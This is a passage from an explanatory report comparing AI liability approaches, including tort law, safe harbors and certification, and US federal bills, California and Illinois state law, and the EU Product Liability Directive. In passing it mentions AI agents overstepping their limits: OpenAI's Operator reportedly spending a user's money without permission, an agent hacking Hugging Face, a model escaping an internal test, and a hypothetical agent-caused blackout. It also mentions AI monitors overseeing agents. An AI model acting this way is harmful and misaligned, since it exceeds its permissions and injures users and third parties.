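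The two sides are closer than the words "gap-filler" and "centerpiece" suggest. Weil's opponents never proposed abolishing lawsuits, and Weil accepts that some harms fall outside tort law altogether. If Meta published a model, Chinese companies learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous model to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay for the resulting accident. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open models directly. He would also consider security rules, with government help, to protect models from foreign spies, and he sees a possible role for subsidies for safety research and for antitrust exemptions that let companies slow down together.

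Events since 2024 haven't settled the argument, because lawmakers have given neither side what it wanted. The gap that tort law was supposed to fill temporarily is still open at the federal level. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents in November 2026, so the central part of Weil's proposal hasn't been enacted either.

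Existing law has become the main federal policy by default. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) called lawsuits under existing laws one of the key ways for victims to get redress in the near term, because federal AI legislation was moving slowly. Bessent and Sacks argue that these laws would work better than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that they may be too weak to hold anyone responsible for harm caused by an agent. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, said the law had not settled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

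### What should obeying a rule prove in court?

If a legislature writes a safety rule, courts have to decide what breaking or obeying it proves in a lawsuit. In American courts, breaking a rule usually counts against a company more than obeying it protects the company.

Shavell's example shows why this can make sense. The low standard works because the most dangerous developer goes beyond it to avoid lawsuits. If basic precautions gave every developer complete protection from liability, that developer would take only basic precautions, and the total cost to society would rise from $4.0 billion to $4.7 billion, which is worse than relying on liability alone. A legislature that wants to offer complete protection therefore has to set a much higher standard, and needs much more information to do so.

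Schwartzstein and Shleifer worked out when complete protection from lawsuits is justified anyway. In their model, a regulator decides in advance, sometimes wrongly, whether a project's design is safe enough to go ahead without extra precautions. They assume the government can't subsidize useful projects, so the only way to encourage them is to shield companies from lawsuits.

They ask whether society would still gain from an unsafe project that took no precautions. Suppose a model with no precautions carries $2 billion of expected harm. If it would bring society $5 billion of benefits, the regulator should shield any developer it clears from liability, because society gains even when the regulator clears an unsafe model by mistake. If the benefits are only $1.5 billion, such a mistake leaves society worse off. Victims should then be able to sue a cleared developer, but courts should award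 lower damages. They think complete protection might suit vaccines and other drugs, but not airplanes.

In the United States, federal approval of a product sometimes protects its maker from state tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the strictest form of federal approval protects the maker of a medical device from state tort claims over its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not stop a patient from suing over inadequate warnings. Sacks feared that an AI company could gain something like Medtronic's protection. But the regulator had reviewed detailed evidence about Medtronic's catheter before approving it, and nobody can yet supply equally good evidence that a frontier model is safe.

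### A safe harbor needs the missing standard

Dean Ball's 2025 framework tries to avoid this problem by putting private organizations in charge of the standards. A government body would license these organizations, and developers could choose to be certified by one. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. If a certifier became too lenient, the government could revoke its license, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

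The plan has some advantages over a government safety code. A private certifier could rewrite its standards every few months, and several certifiers could try different approaches. Developers would know before a release what they had to do to avoid being sued, instead of learning it from a jury years later. They would also have a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation, because they could lose their protection.

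But each certifier would still have to decide what makes a model safe, and supporters of liability favored it because nobody knew how to write that standard. If a certifier gets it wrong, the safe harbor means that victims lose the legal remedy that was supposed to make up for the missing standard. The government would face the same problem, since it couldn't tell that a certifier was too lenient without some idea of how strict it should be.

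A certifier could avoid the problem by checking whether a developer followed its procedures, such as running the tests it had promised, keeping records of its agents' actions and giving outside experts enough time. These checks are useful, but a developer can pass all of them and still release a dangerous model. In the blackout example, the ventilator patient's family might be unable to sue because the developer had followed its procedures, even though nobody had found that the model was safe.

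A legislature could give certified developers weaker protection than immunity. It could tell courts to presume that a certified developer took due care, and let victims rebut this by showing, for example, that the developer had hidden alarming test results from the certifier. Or it could protect developers only from punitive damages. Weaker legal protection makes it matter less that nobody knows exactly what to certify, but it also gives developers less reason to apply for certification.

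The lack of a safety standard can also be a problem in lawsuits. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Dickinson Wright. If the court agreed, it would impose a safety requirement on one company before any further harm occurred. The third party would then need a standard for deciding which guardrails to approve.

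### What Congress has considered

Most of the main proposals let courts decide how much safety is required. The table compares three American proposals with the European law and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Measure | When a company is liable | Who can sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, broken warranties or a defective model, even if the developer took all possible care | Individuals, groups of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
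| AI Agent Accountability Act | Inadequate safeguards against hacking, or running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Federal and state attorneys general, and probably hacking victims | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm caused by a developer's agents | People harmed, including third parties | Discussion draft from October 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product, including software, regardless of fault | People, but not companies | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
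| California's SB 1047 | Failure to take reasonable care against critical harm, among other duties | Mainly the state attorney general | Vetoed in September 2024 |

Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate with Hawley in 2025. The bill comes closest to using liability instead of rules. Its supporters stress that it doesn't prescribe the steps companies must take, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. They rely on the threat of damages to make developers design safe products.

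The bill would remove several obstacles facing the blackout's victims. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide, settling a question that state courts have left open. It counts financial loss as harm, so the baker could claim for lost sales as well as spoiled cream. However, the list of people who can sue mentions individuals and not companies, so if the bakery were incorporated, a court would have to decide whether it qualified.

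The bill would also cover small losses. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes how OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a person's money without permission. Under the bill, that person could sue, or a state attorney general could sue on behalf of thousands of customers at once.

The bill would also bar developers from using contract terms that waive these rights, rule out a court or unreasonably limit liability. This matters because companies are increasingly using contracts to shift responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright quotes one large provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes made by the provider's AI.

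A deployer, a company that uses or operates somebody else's AI system, would usually be able to leave the lawsuit if the developer was in court and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay instead. A hospital would therefore have a good reason to avoid an agent from a developer with no money. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers before offering their systems there.

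The bill is less clear on the point that matters most to Weil's argument. It makes a developer strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer "exercised all possible care", but someone still has to decide what counts as defective. For a negligent design, victims must generally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill doesn't repeat this requirement for strict liability. If courts apply it there anyway, a developer could escape strict liability for a danger that nobody knew how to remove. Otherwise, the bill would give developers much more reason to look for new precautions.

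Courts could also infer a defect from the accident itself. If AI agents shut down a power station in a way that ordinarily happens only because of a defect, and no other cause fully explained it, victims wouldn't have to identify the specific flaw. This would help victims a great deal when even the model's developers can't explain its behavior.

The bill imposes strict liability only for a product that was defective when the developer sold or distributed it. Like existing product liability law, it might therefore not cover a model that escaped from an internal test, the kind of accident that started much of the 2026 debate. Even in a negligence claim, the bill's test for a defective design is based on the time of sale or distribution.

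Durbin and Hawley also planned for future safety rules in their U.S. Senate bill. Under the bill, a product that violates an applicable safety statute is automatically defective with respect to the risk the statute addresses, but a product that complies can still be found defective. This follows the usual American approach and lets Congress add a low standard later without removing the incentive to exceed it.

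The bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. That could help people whom a chatbot has already hurt. But the law can't change how careful developers were before it passed, and they would probably argue that it's unfair to judge them by a rule that didn't exist when they released their models.

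### Who pays for an agent that hacks?

Hawley's other bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals directly with attacks like the one on Hugging Face. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026. It would loosen the requirement of intent or knowledge that makes federal hacking law hard to use against a developer.

Under the bill, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Someone who knowingly ran an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. Attorneys general could ask a court to block either party. The existing hacking statute lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000, so Hugging Face could probably use the new rules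 to recover the cost of its investigation.

Hawley had earlier promised to make companies liable when they designed agents "in a reckless fashion", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. A duty to provide reasonable safeguards requires more of developers than a ban on recklessness. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny having reason to know about them. The case would depend on whether its isolated environment was a reasonable safeguard.

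That question requires the court to consider due care again. Chris Painter, who runs the testing organization METR, told Hawley's subcommittee that agents now often work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A jury would have to decide whether such a monitor was good enough. The possibility of prison could push executives to choose precautions that look convincing to a jury over ones that work better.

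Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a third proposal on 7 October, a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (announcement carried by Targeted News Service). The draft is meant to clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause, and it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). People hurt by a blackout that a model caused are third parties even if they never used the model.

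On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats were therefore proposing both lawsuits and broader AI legislation.

In March, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. It includes negligence, strict liability and warranty claims much like those in the AI LEAD Act, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains. It would also give chatbot companies a duty of care that regulators could enforce. Despite its name, the draft goes well beyond the existing liability law that Trump's officials prefer.

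Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### Could a federal rulebook weaken state tort law?

Trahan had already helped write safety rules. In June 2026, she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and accept outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Companies that failed to comply could face civil penalties and court orders.

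Her two drafts together come close to what Shavell recommends. The rules would require some basic precautions from everyone, and lawsuits would give the more dangerous developers a reason to go further. But developers would write their own plans, so those duties don't guarantee adequate precautions. The duty to follow a plan might still help victims, who could argue that a developer violated a federal safety statute by breaking its plan.

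According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but preserve state laws that apply to everyone. Ordinary negligence law should therefore survive, since it applies to trucking companies as much as to AI developers. A state statute that made only frontier developers strictly liable would be more likely to be overridden. A developer could argue that the statute regulates model development, and the state could reply that it regulates only the harm models do after release. The draft would strengthen the state's reply because it also leaves states free to regulate what happens after a model is deployed.

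Amodei's outline of 30 November would also leave state tort law in place alongside federal safety thresholds. A developer that met every threshold could still lose a lawsuit in state court if it had ignored a danger the thresholds didn't cover. Shavell's model favors this combination, provided someone can decide where to set the thresholds.

### What the states have done

California tried to combine a safety law with liability in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, hire auditors and take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths. The state's attorney general would have enforced these duties, and the bill gave victims no new right to sue over them. Courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety plan and how the plan compared with those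 of similar developers.

The bill therefore let the industry partly set the level of care, as negligence law often does. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The law he signed a year later, SB 53, keeps the published safety frameworks and the incident reports. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that it dropped other provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied against them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. That is too little to influence a decision about precautions that cost $1 billion, so most of the deterrence has to come from ordinary tort law.

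In September 2026, California added a system of private auditing. Early versions of the bill, SB 813, came close to Ball's safe harbor. They would have given developers a defense against some injury claims if an approved private organization had certified their models. Under the law that Newsom signed on 9 September, audits are voluntary, though an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

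A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. For example, an auditor can't assess its own earlier work or audit a company in which it has a financial interest that could reasonably be expected to affect its judgment. The state planned to make registration compulsory in 2029, but on 18 September Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year earlier.

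These audits assess whether an AI system or model complies with state law. Because SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be, an auditor can check whether a developer followed its published framework, but not whether its model is safe enough. If the framework was weak, a clean audit shows only that the developer did what it had promised. A court should therefore give the audit some weight as evidence of honesty, but much less as evidence that releasing the model was reasonable.

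Newsom may eventually want more than documents from frontier companies. According to Mondaq, his September order raised the possibility of placing auditors inside them and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Auditors who worked alongside a company's engineers could see dangers missing from its framework. They could also give damaging testimony if the company ignored their warnings.

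The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, SB 3444, would offer developers far more protection than California's audits do. It would shield a developer from liability for critical harms as long as the developer hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. A developer that published its reports but carelessly failed to take thorough precautions could therefore owe nothing for a disaster that killed hundreds of people.

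The Illinois bill is hard to defend with Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument. They would shield companies whose projects a regulator has examined and cleared, whereas the bill calls for published reports. Their case for complete protection also weakens as the expected harm grows, yet the bill protects developers specifically from liability for the largest harms. OpenAI could reply that no company can insure against such disasters and that one jury verdict could destroy it. That is a reason to consider capping liability, which would still leave victims some compensation.

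Other states have proposed both wider liability and new defenses. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois and New York that would apply product liability to AI systems that are unreasonably dangerous or lack adequate warnings. Some states instead offer protection to companies that follow risk management practices such as those in NIST's framework. The framework helps a company organize its search for risks but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could follow it carefully and still release a model that a court would consider too dangerous.

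### Europe kept one of its two liability laws

The European Union began with rules and then tried to add liability. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the AI Act. The directive would have helped people sue under each country's law on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output.

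The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who want to prove that an AI company was careless must therefore rely on national laws, which vary by country.

The revised Product Liability Directive survived and applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

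The directive also links lawsuits to safety rules. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage a victim suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. The maker can try to prove otherwise. Obeying the rules doesn't generally protect a maker, although it can escape liability if the law required the feature that made the product defective. Europeans harmed by AI could therefore use specific safety requirements to support their claims, and could still sue where no such requirement exists.

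The directive covers fewer losses than the AI LEAD Act would. If a defective model caused a blackout in part of Europe, the ventilator patient's family could claim for his death, and households could claim for spoiled food. The baker couldn't claim for lost sales, or for butter and cream meant only for business use. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which could leave out some of the open models that are hardest to control. Because it applies only to products a company has put on the market or into service, it would probably not cover agents that escaped from a developer's internal test.
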